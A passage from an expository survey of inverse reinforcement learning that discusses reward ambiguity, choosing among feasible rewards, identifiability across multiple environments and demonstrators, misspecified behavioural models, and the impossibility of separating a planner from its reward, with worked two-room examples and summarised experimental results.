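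When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing $v$ by least squares so that the reward depends as little as possible on the action. In the two rooms, this gives the bonus of 0.16 and the switching cost of 1.12, up to an added constant. Using this rule means assuming that the agent cares mainly about where it is.

**Margin.** Ng and Russell's heuristic for exactly optimal agents maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. The rewards must be bounded, because otherwise scaling them up would always increase the gap. For the agent that heads for room 1, with room rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the method assigns 1 to room 1 and −1 to room 2. These numbers come from the limits the analyst chose. The method assumes that the agent's alternatives were much worse than what it did, but the behaviour shows only that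 they were no better.

**Sparsity.** Ng and Russell also subtracted a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards, to favour reward functions that are zero in most states. This assumes that the agent cares about few things. But several reward functions can be equally sparse. In the two rooms, the analyst can use the two free values to set any two of the four rewards to zero, which gives six feasible reward functions with two non-zero values each. Their predictions for the broken switch range from 0.50 to 0.93. Three of the six tie for the smallest sum of absolute rewards, 2.23, and predict 0.56, 0.77 and 0.90, so minimising that sum doesn't identify a single reward function either.

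The maximum entropy principle selects a policy, but it does not select a single reward from that policy's feasible set. Two sets of reward weights that differ only by shaping lead to the same maximum entropy policy.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior probability distribution over rewards and updates it with the data. Two rewards in the same feasible set give every record the same probability, so the data never change their relative odds. If one starts out ten times as likely as the other, it will still be ten times as likely after a million demonstrations.

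A uniform prior over rewards can strongly favour some policies over others, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. In the two-room example, if each of the four rewards is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, the deterministic policies have these chances of being optimal:

| Policy | Chance of being optimal |
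|---|---|
| Make for room 1 | 34.0% |
| Make for room 2 | 34.0% |
| Always switch | 29.2% |
| Always stay | 2.9% |

"Always stay" is rarely optimal because a patient agent would move to the better room unless staying in room 1 were worth almost the same as staying in room 2. Before observing any behaviour, an analyst with this prior considers an agent that goes to room 1 almost twelve times as likely as one that always stays.

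**The reward centroid.** Lazzati and Metelli limit the size of the values and advantages that a reward produces, rather than the size of the reward. All deterministic policies then have feasible sets of equal volume. For Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents, the same holds for all policies that give every action at least some minimum probability. The analyst averages all the rewards in the observed policy's bounded feasible set. Since a policy's value is linear in the reward, the policy that performs best on average over this set is optimal for the average reward, or centroid.

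The centroid has a simple formula under each behavioural model, up to rescaling and an added constant. For a soft-optimal agent, it is the log-policy reward, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, because the limits on $v$ are symmetric around zero and its positive and negative values cancel in the average. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability to that of the most likely action in the same state. For an exactly optimal agent, it is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others in every state the agent visits.

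These formulas don't contain the transition probabilities, so the analyst can estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone. If the behavioural model is right, an optimal policy for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. In a new environment it may not be, and the prior may no longer treat all policies equally.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid, in a new environment where each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The learner tended to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited. That is reasonable if the expert valued the actions themselves, but an expert that had pressed the right arrow to reach something on the right would press the left arrow in the new environment.

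An analyst can also look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all feasible rewards, without choosing one of them. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this too requires a limit on the rewards, because otherwise every policy's worst-case loss would be infinite. The choice of limit can bias the result, the calculation is hard in general, and the resulting policy may be too cautious to be useful.

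## Reducing the ambiguity with more environments and more demonstrators

Rules for choosing one reward from a feasible set use assumptions where evidence is missing, but an analyst who can watch the agent in a different environment gets more evidence. In the two-room world, even an unlimited record made while the switch in room 1 works can't determine $v_1 - v_2$, the difference in value between the rooms, but a record made after the switch breaks can determine it.

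### What two environments leave undetermined

For a soft-optimal agent, the undetectable changes to the reward have the form $v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$, so they depend on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. If the agent has the same reward in two environments, observing it in both leaves a change undetectable only if it is undetectable in each environment separately.

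In the two rooms, these are the undetectable changes before and after the switch in room 1 breaks, where $v$ and $w$ can be any pairs of numbers:

| Action | Switch works | Switch in room 1 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | $0.1v_1$ | $0.1w_1$ |
| Switch from room 1 | $v_1 - 0.9v_2$ | $0.1w_1$ |
| Stay in room 2 | $0.1v_2$ | $0.1w_2$ |
| Switch from room 2 | $v_2 - 0.9v_1$ | $w_2 - 0.9w_1$ |

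A change is undetectable in both environments only if some choice of $v_1, v_2, w_1, w_2$ makes the two columns equal. The rows for staying require $w_1 = v_1$ and $w_2 = v_2$. The row for switching from room 1 then requires $v_1 - 0.9v_2 = 0.1v_1$, so $v_1 = v_2$. Such a change adds the same amount to all four rewards, which never affects behaviour.

The analyst can calculate $v_1 - v_2$ from the agent's behaviour with the broken switch, where its log-odds of choosing "stay" in room 1 are $1.386 - 0.9\,(v_1 - v_2)$. If the agent chooses "stay" 75 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 1.099 and $v_1 - v_2$ is 0.32. The reward for switching is then lower than the reward for staying by 1.10 in room 1 and 1.13 in room 2. A single difference of 1.12 in both rooms also fitted the original record, but only the second environment gives the analyst a reason to think the difference is the same in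 both.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result: if adding a constant is the only change that is undetectable in both environments, the two policies identify the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For environment $i$, let $M_i$ be the matrix that turns $v$ into the corresponding undetectable change, with one row per state-action pair and one column per state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

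$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,M_1 \;\; M_2\,] = 2|S| - 1,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. The two matrices have $2|S|$ columns between them, and constants always make one column redundant. The condition rules out any further redundancy. For the two rooms the rank must be 3, and it is. Rolland and colleagues also tried 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time.

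Changing only the discount factor can be enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that this works in exactly those environments where a single policy would identify a state-only reward. These include the two rooms but not the chessboard grid, where the agent must move at every step.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are used. If the agent can't affect part of the state, such as the weather, then an extra reward for every sunny day can't affect its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is unidentifiable in this case, even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments.

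### When the environments are too similar

Even when the rank condition holds, the analyst needs more data when the environments are more alike. Suppose the switch in room 1 fails once in a hundred attempts instead of always. The rank is still 3, but an error of 0.01 in the new log-odds of staying in room 1 shifts the estimate of $v_1 - v_2$ by about 1.7, compared with 0.01 when the switch always fails.

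In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which this leads to recovering the exact opposite of the true reward. Two demonstrators both prefer the same one of two states. Their actions have no effect on where they go in one environment and a very small effect in the other. The rank condition holds, but both demonstrators choose nearly at random, so their behaviour is also almost optimal for the opposite reward. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward tends to leave the state it should stay in.

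They measure how different two environments are by the angle between their sets of undetectable changes. In the two rooms, each set is a line once constants are ignored. The lines for the working and broken switches meet at about 32 degrees. If the switch fails only once in a hundred attempts, the angle is 0.2 degrees. With more states, the sets have more dimensions, and the relevant angle $\theta$ is the smallest one left once constants are ignored.

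Suppose each of two demonstrators falls short of soft-optimal behaviour by at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the inferred reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent trained on that reward, in any environment, then loses at most

$$\frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

under the true reward. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large. The constant $C$ can be enormous. For rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, their formula for it includes a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. In a simulated grid with two demonstrators, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle, and the inferred reward worked better under a south wind.

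If the transition probabilities are estimated, random errors can make a pair of environments pass the rank test when the true pair would fail. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix, which is zero when the test fails, to exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error.

### Designing experiments for an exactly optimal agent

An exactly optimal agent reveals only which options it prefers, so two environments are rarely enough to identify its reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a small number of well-designed environments can be enough. They consider rewards that are functions of the state, and accept that no experiment can determine the reward's units or zero point.

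If the analyst can choose any transition probabilities, the procedure is a series of simple choices:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two pays more. Repeat with the winners until only the best state is left, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability $p$ or to the worst state otherwise.
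3. If the agent gambles, lower $p$ for that state. If it stays, raise $p$. Each round halves the range in which the state's reward can lie.

The analyst can run these choices in all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision. For 100 states, about 20 experiments determine every reward to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

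Most experimenters have less control. A psychologist studying a mouse can move the walls of a maze but can't make the mouse jump from one corner to another. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose choosing the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

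They tested an approximate version on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 even for the best method. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with greedy selection and 0.97 with the better of two random rules, a level greedy selection reached after 16 mazes. The analyst saw the agent's complete policy in each maze, which real observers rarely do.

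### Choosing environments when demonstrations are scarce

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Victor Villin and colleagues, studies an analyst who sees only a few trajectories at a time. In each round, the analyst chooses one environment from a fixed list and watches a soft-optimal demonstrator act in it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The analyst aims to infer a reward that works well in every environment on the list.

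The method uses the curvature matrix $H_P$ of the min-max loss, which measures how strongly behaviour in environment $P$ responds to changes in the weights. The weight directions orthogonal to the undetectable ones form the identifiable subspace of $P$, and demonstrations in $P$ provide information only about the part of the reward in that subspace. Together, demonstrations in all the listed environments provide information about every direction in the sum of their identifiable subspaces.

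Let $H_k$ be the sum of the curvature matrices for the first $k$ rounds. It records how much information the analyst has collected in each direction. The information gain of an environment is

$$g_k(P) = \max_x \frac{x^\top H_P\, x}{x^\top H_k\, x},$$

where $x$ ranges over the directions that some environment on the list can identify. The gain is large if behaviour in $P$ depends on some aspect of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The inferred reward is likely to work badly in such an environment, and a demonstration there is also especially informative. After many records with a working switch, for example, the broken switch has a high gain and another record with the working switch has a low one.

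The analyst can't calculate the gains at the start, because the curvature depends on the unknown weights. The method therefore has two phases:

- **Warm-up.** The analyst cycles through the list until every identifiable direction has enough information for the estimated curvature to be close to the true one.
- **Active phase.** In each round, the analyst chooses the environment with the largest estimated gain, then updates the reward.

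Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss across the listed environments falls as $1/n$ in the number of rounds $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. If an analyst keeps cycling through the list instead, the guarantee gets worse as the list gets longer, because many rounds may use environments that add no new information.

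The comparison of the methods used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The analyst had a list of ten environments and saw 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 environments that were not on the list.

| Method | Listed environments differ evenly | Listed environments differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
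| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments differed from each other by similar amounts, the active rule selected each about equally often, so it had little advantage over cycling through them. Its advantage was much larger when some environments were nearly redundant and others were unusual. Inferred rewards carried over to new environments better than copied policies only when the demonstrations came from several environments. With demonstrations from one environment, the inferred reward did worse than the copied policy, even though transfer to new environments is the usual argument for inferring a reward.

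In a second test, the list contained 100 random mazes. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. The theorem covers the version with a warm-up, which did not achieve this saving and took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the simpler version. Villin and colleagues can't calculate the required warm-up length in practice, so they set it to a third of the budget, which seems to have been too long.

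The active rule often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. A soft-optimal agent in an open maze of this kind wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment doesn't need to remove all the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the observed policies predicts the right behaviour in the new environment if and only if every change to the reward that is undetectable in all the old environments is also undetectable in the new one. This condition holds exactly when watching a demonstrator in the new environment would not narrow the set of candidate rewards any further.

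The weather example meets this condition as long as the agent still can't influence the weather. An analyst can predict the agent's choices correctly without knowing how much it enjoys sunshine. The prediction can fail once the agent can travel somewhere sunnier.

Rolland and colleagues showed this on a grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. The reward could not be identified, and after four demonstrators with different wind patterns, more demonstrators added no information about it. But the inferred reward led to the correct policy under a wind pattern that none of the demonstrators had faced.

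They found the same in a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Even so, observing firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict investment when the standard deviation was 0.6. When the analyst also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments identified the weights exactly.

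With demonstrations from a single environment and no restriction on the form of the reward, exact transfer fails even for some environments arbitrarily close to the original. But if the rewards are bounded, a small change in the environment causes only a limited loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, apart from errors in fitting the demonstrations, this loss is at most proportional to $\sin^2\theta_{\max}$, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the undetectable reward changes in the old and new environments.

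More demonstrations don't help if the new environment depends on something that none of the old ones reveal. Villin and colleagues split the loss in a new environment into a part that falls as $1/n$ and a part that stays the same however many demonstrations the analyst collects. Only a different list of environments can reduce the constant part. In the two rooms, more demonstrations with the working switch don't help an analyst who has seen only that switch predict what the agent will do with the broken one.

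### Combining imperfect demonstrators

Sometimes the environment is fixed but several people demonstrate the task, none of them perfectly. Kim and colleagues assume the analyst can state a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return. A reward is a candidate if no demonstrator's shortfall under it exceeds their limit. If the demonstrators are exactly optimal, the limits are zero and the candidates form the ordinary feasible set.

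Each demonstrator adds linear constraints, so the set of candidates can shrink but not grow. Kim and colleagues scale occupancies to sum to one and consider non-negative rewards that also sum to one. Suppose the existing demonstrators have visited $N$ state-action pairs between them, and a new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of its time on other pairs. The set must shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below $\alpha/N$.

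A reward of $1/N$ on each of the $N$ pairs already visited and zero elsewhere shows why. The existing demonstrators always earn the maximum under this reward, so it is a candidate. The new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of its time on other pairs, so it falls short of the maximum by $\alpha/N$. If this shortfall exceeds that demonstrator's limit, the reward is no longer a candidate. With 50 visited pairs and a new demonstrator that spends a fifth of its time elsewhere, the limit must be below 0.004 to rule out this reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less strict limit may also shrink the set of candidates.

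Kim and colleagues then ask how well the remaining candidate rewards explain an optimal demonstrator whom the analyst never sees. They measure this by the optimal demonstrator's largest shortfall under any of them, and prove two bounds.

**Demonstrators who are nearly optimal together.** If we average the demonstrators' occupancies and their limits using the same weights, whatever those weights are, then the optimal demonstrator's shortfall under every candidate is at most the average limit plus the total absolute difference between the average occupancy and the optimal demonstrator's occupancy. This is because the average behaviour is within the average limit under every candidate and, since no reward exceeds 1, the difference in occupancy adds at most its own size.

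Demonstrators who are individually poor but varied can together ensure that the optimal demonstrator's shortfall is at most $\delta$. They do so if, for each reward that would make this shortfall larger, at least one of them rules that reward out. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which an imperfect demonstrator rules out such a reward. There must be a comparison reward under which the optimal demonstrator's behaviour is best and the imperfect demonstrator's shortfall is within $\delta$ of its limit. Moving from the comparison reward to the wrong reward must also raise the optimal demonstrator's return by more than the imperfect demonstrator's. The imperfect demonstrator's shortfall then exceeds its limit under the wrong reward.

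The experiment tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In one case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and in the other, each knew a single, different portal. A constant reward always remains a candidate, so the inferred reward was the candidate that most favoured the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. The table shows the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

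| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Intersecting sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersecting sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method gives high rewards to common actions. When each demonstrator knows one portal, 19 out of 20 ignore any given shortcut, so adding demonstrators hardly helps. The comparison used the same temperature for every demonstrator, and a version that estimated each one's skill might have done better.

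Kim and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to simple tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made a dummy call in place of the others. The trained model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent that a constant reward would achieve. The experiment did not use the scores to train a model to produce better answers.

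All of this depends on the stated limits. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the first of three options and 0 for the others, and a demonstrator chooses the first option 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, so its shortfall is 0.4. If the analyst sets the limit at 0.2, the true reward is excluded, and every remaining candidate gives the first option at most 0.5 more than the second. The analyst gets no warning, because a constant reward satisfies any limit, so the set of candidates is never empty.

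A loose enough limit keeps the true reward but may exclude very few others. The guarantee for varied demonstrators requires limits close to their actual shortfalls, which an analyst who doesn't know the reward will struggle to estimate. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. This check requires an independent way to tell good performance from bad.

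### Whether the reward stays the same

Combining environments makes sense only if the reward is the same in all of them. Drivers in two cities may want different things, and one person's aims may change between two observations. The experiments with several environments don't test this assumption, because the researchers gave every simulated demonstrator the same reward.

The data allow a partial check of the assumption that the environments share a reward. Two environments with 100 squares and four moves each give 600 independent frequencies, while a shared reward has 399 unknowns apart from the constant. If the rank condition holds, the frequencies must satisfy 201 additional equations, and a clear violation means that the reward changed or another assumption is wrong. The two rooms have four frequencies and three unknowns, which leaves one equation as a check.

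That check can miss a serious error. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.16 for being in room 1 and a penalty of 1.12 for walking between rooms. With working switches, it stays with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.7 in room 2, as before. When the switch in room 1 breaks, choosing "switch" there no longer involves walking, so it carries no penalty and the agent chooses each action half the time. An analyst who assumes that the break leaves each action's reward unchanged infers that $v_1 - v_2$ is 1.54, and therefore that switching has no penalty in room 1 and a penalty of 2.23 in room 2.

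This reward fits everything the analyst has seen. With it, the analyst correctly predicts that the agent stays in room 2 with probability 0.48 when the switch in room 1 is broken. If the switch in room 2 broke as well, the analyst would expect the agent to choose "stay" there 90 per cent of the time, but the agent would do so only half the time.

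## How a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the inferred reward

The behaviour set depends on the behavioural model as much as on the reward family, and a good fit doesn't show that the analyst chose the right model. If the analyst allows every reward on rooms and actions, soft optimality and Boltzmann rationality both reproduce the two-room agent's staying probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 exactly, but they imply different best actions in room 2. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes the best action most often, and this agent stays in room 2 on 70 per cent of occasions, so staying must be best there. If the agent is softly optimal instead, a perfect planner would leave for room 1 under every reward that fits the record. An analyst who wanted to help the agent would therefore give opposite advice about room 2 under the two models.

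If the wrong model can't produce the behaviour, projection still returns the closest policy the model can produce, and the analyst infers a reward from that policy. People's mistakes are often systematic, which makes them easy to confuse with preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an analyst who attributed the delay to a weakness for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

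### What robustness requires

Skalse and Abate ask how far the true behavioural model can differ from the assumed one before the inferred reward is wrong. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the true one. An agent with reward $R^*$ follows the policy $g(R^*)$, and with unlimited data the analyst finds some reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. The inference succeeds if $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$. This can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

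1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent. Any reward the analyst infers is then as good as the true one.
2. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce.
3. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent. The analyst would therefore succeed if $f$ were the true model.
4. $f$ and $g$ differ, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

Requiring that $f$ can produce all of $g$'s policies ensures that the demonstrator's policy is in $f$'s behaviour set. If $f$ produces only deterministic policies and the demonstrator randomises, no reward satisfies $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$, so $R_H$ is undefined and the result depends on the algorithm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate suggest that one common violation is harmless. If the demonstrator never takes some action and the model gives every action positive probability, most sensible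 algorithms will infer a very low probability for that action.

More generally, the analyst can choose a measure of distance and project each policy from the true model onto the nearest policy that $f$ can produce. The true model followed by this projection is a combined map from rewards to policies that $f$ can produce, and the analyst can then check the other conditions for it.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

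Skalse and Abate prove that a model $f$ that meets the third condition is robust to $g$ exactly when $g$ amounts to replacing each reward with an equivalent one and then applying $f$. A wrong temperature fits this description because it only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 when it is really 2 infers half the true reward.

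| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Soft-optimal | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | Wrong temperature only |

If an agent is exactly optimal and shows all its optimal actions, any other model of its behaviour must mislead the analyst about some reward. This is because the agent's behaviour changes if and only if its set of optimal policies changes, so replacing its reward with an equivalent one has no effect on what it does.

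None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. The cause is the ambiguity that remains even under a correct model. Suppose the two-room agent is soft-optimal with a discount factor of 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.89. If $s'$ is the room an action leads to, the rewards that fit the record under this assumption are

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - 0.89\,v(s') = \big[\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - 0.9\,v(s')\big] + 0.01\,v(s').$$

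The reward in brackets explains the behaviour correctly. The last term is a spurious bonus for going to a room with a high $v$. If $v$ is 0 in room 1 and 30 in room 2, the bonus for going to room 2 is 0.3, which is enough to make a perfect planner settle in room 2 instead of room 1. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if $v$ is larger, and the data place no limit on $v$. A slightly wrong transition probability has a similar effect when an action's possible results have large rewards of opposite sign.

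Skalse and Abate also measure the error on a scale from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for two opposite rewards. They prove that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong, no upper bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed for this error.

Small errors in the policy can also reverse the inferred preferences. If two rooms differ only in that room 1 gives 0.01 more reward than room 2, a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 chooses room 1 with probability 0.502, compared with 0.498 if room 1 gives 0.01 less. An analyst estimating the policy from a sample can easily confuse these two cases. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this problem, because rewards close to zero produce almost the same behaviour whichever outcomes they rank higher. Their proof relies only on such rewards, which they consider unlikely in practice,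 and they suggest requiring rewards to have some minimum size.

These are all worst cases over every possible reward, and a restricted family may exclude them. If the reward depends only on the room, the log-odds of choosing room 1 are the discount factor times the difference between the rooms' rewards. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 then overestimates the difference by 12.5 per cent but still identifies the better room. Skalse and Abate give a more extreme case, in which only one transition has a non-zero reward. The discount factor then does not affect which policies are optimal, so assuming a wrong value does no harm.

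### Whether better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether reducing the error in the behavioural model also reduces the error in the inferred reward. They fit the reward's parameters $\theta$ by maximum likelihood and assume that a correct model would identify them uniquely. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the true and assumed policies, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

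When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This can be proved by constructing, for any assumed model and any record of actions, a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except for a sharp spike in probability around each recorded action. This demonstrator can have any true reward parameters, including ones far from those the analyst infers.

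In a version of their example, a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, which is largest when $a = \theta$. The analyst assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, sees a single choice of 0.99 and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. In fact $\theta$ is close to 0, but the person has an odd attraction to numbers extremely close to 0.99, which multiplies the probability density there by a billion. If the affected interval is a trillionth wide, the divergence between the true and assumed policies is only about 0.01 nats.

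The record counts as likely in this construction because 0.99 is at the peak of the person's probability density, yet the person would choose a number from that interval only about six times in 10,000. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the bias has to coincide with the actions the analyst happened to record.

**When the error stays small.** Their positive result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the parameters, meaning it curves downwards by at least some $c > 0$ in every direction. If $D$ is the average divergence between the two policies at the true parameters $\theta^*$, the expected squared error of the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ is at most $2D/c$.

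With unlimited data, the argument is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average negative log-probability that the assumed model gives to the demonstrator's actions. At the true parameters, this loss exceeds the entropy of the demonstrator's choices by exactly $D$. No model can bring the loss below that entropy, so fitting the parameters can reduce it by at most $D$. Because the loss is lowest at $\tilde\theta$ and curves upwards by at least $c$,

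$$\frac{c}{2}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; D.$$

Suppose the two-room agent's reluctance to move is a bias and the true difference between the rooms is 0.16. An analyst who assumes an unbiased soft-optimal agent infers 0.45, an error of 0.29. $D$ is 0.137 nats and the curvature is at least 0.19 between the two values, so the bound on the error is about 1.2.

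Concavity roughly means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that even a 3-by-3 grid can violate this. In their example, the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Moving up is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound $D$ for a demonstrator with the wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about transitions, but these bounds can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500 nats. Even a model that gave every observed action a probability of one in a thousand would have a divergence of at most 7 nats.

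One set of experiments used three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares, where reaching a goal was worth 3 and stopping at a nearer waypoint was worth 1. Moves did not go as intended 30 per cent of the time. The simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily, but the analyst assumed they were soft-optimal and did neither. The other experiments used Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Each simulated record contained 10,000 observations of a pilot who either misjudged the thrusters or was still learning to fly.

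Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and treated it as the true policy. They then moved the assumed model in steps from near-optimal play towards that policy. In every experiment, a more accurate behavioural model gave a more accurate reward, and there was no sign of a small model error causing a large reward error.

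The evidence is encouraging but narrow. Each experiment had only one unknown parameter, and the experiment with human players moved the assumed model straight towards the correct one. A researcher who adds biases to a model one at a time doesn't know which direction leads to the correct model.

Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward, that it is unclear when strong concavity holds, and that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of results are compatible. The loss is flat along any direction that behaviour can't reveal, so $c$ is zero there and Hong and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing. The large $v$ in the discount example is an error in such a direction.

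### Why behaviour can't separate a planner from its reward

An analyst who doesn't trust any standard model might try to infer the behavioural model from the data along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They call the behavioural model a planner and look for pairs of a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ that produce the observed policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its reward and always returns $\pi$. For a deterministic policy, three pairs always fit:

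- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.

On these accounts, the agent wants nothing, gets exactly what it wants, or always does what it likes least. Lazzati and Metelli's centroid also assigns an exactly optimal agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does. Their method avoids this problem only by assuming which planner the agent uses.

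Any explanation also has an opposite that implies the same behaviour in every environment. A planner that competently pursues $R$ behaves the same way as one that works equally hard against its own reward when that reward is $-R$. Watching the agent in more environments therefore can't separate the two explanations, which makes this ambiguity worse than the kind that remains when the behavioural model is known. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues that applies when an analyst can't rule out any reward. Whatever policy the analyst adopts, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst possible.

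A preference for simple explanations, the usual way around results like this, does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any pair that fits into the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also build each of the three degenerate pairs from the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. The opposite of any pair is about as simple as the original, since it needs only two extra minus signs.

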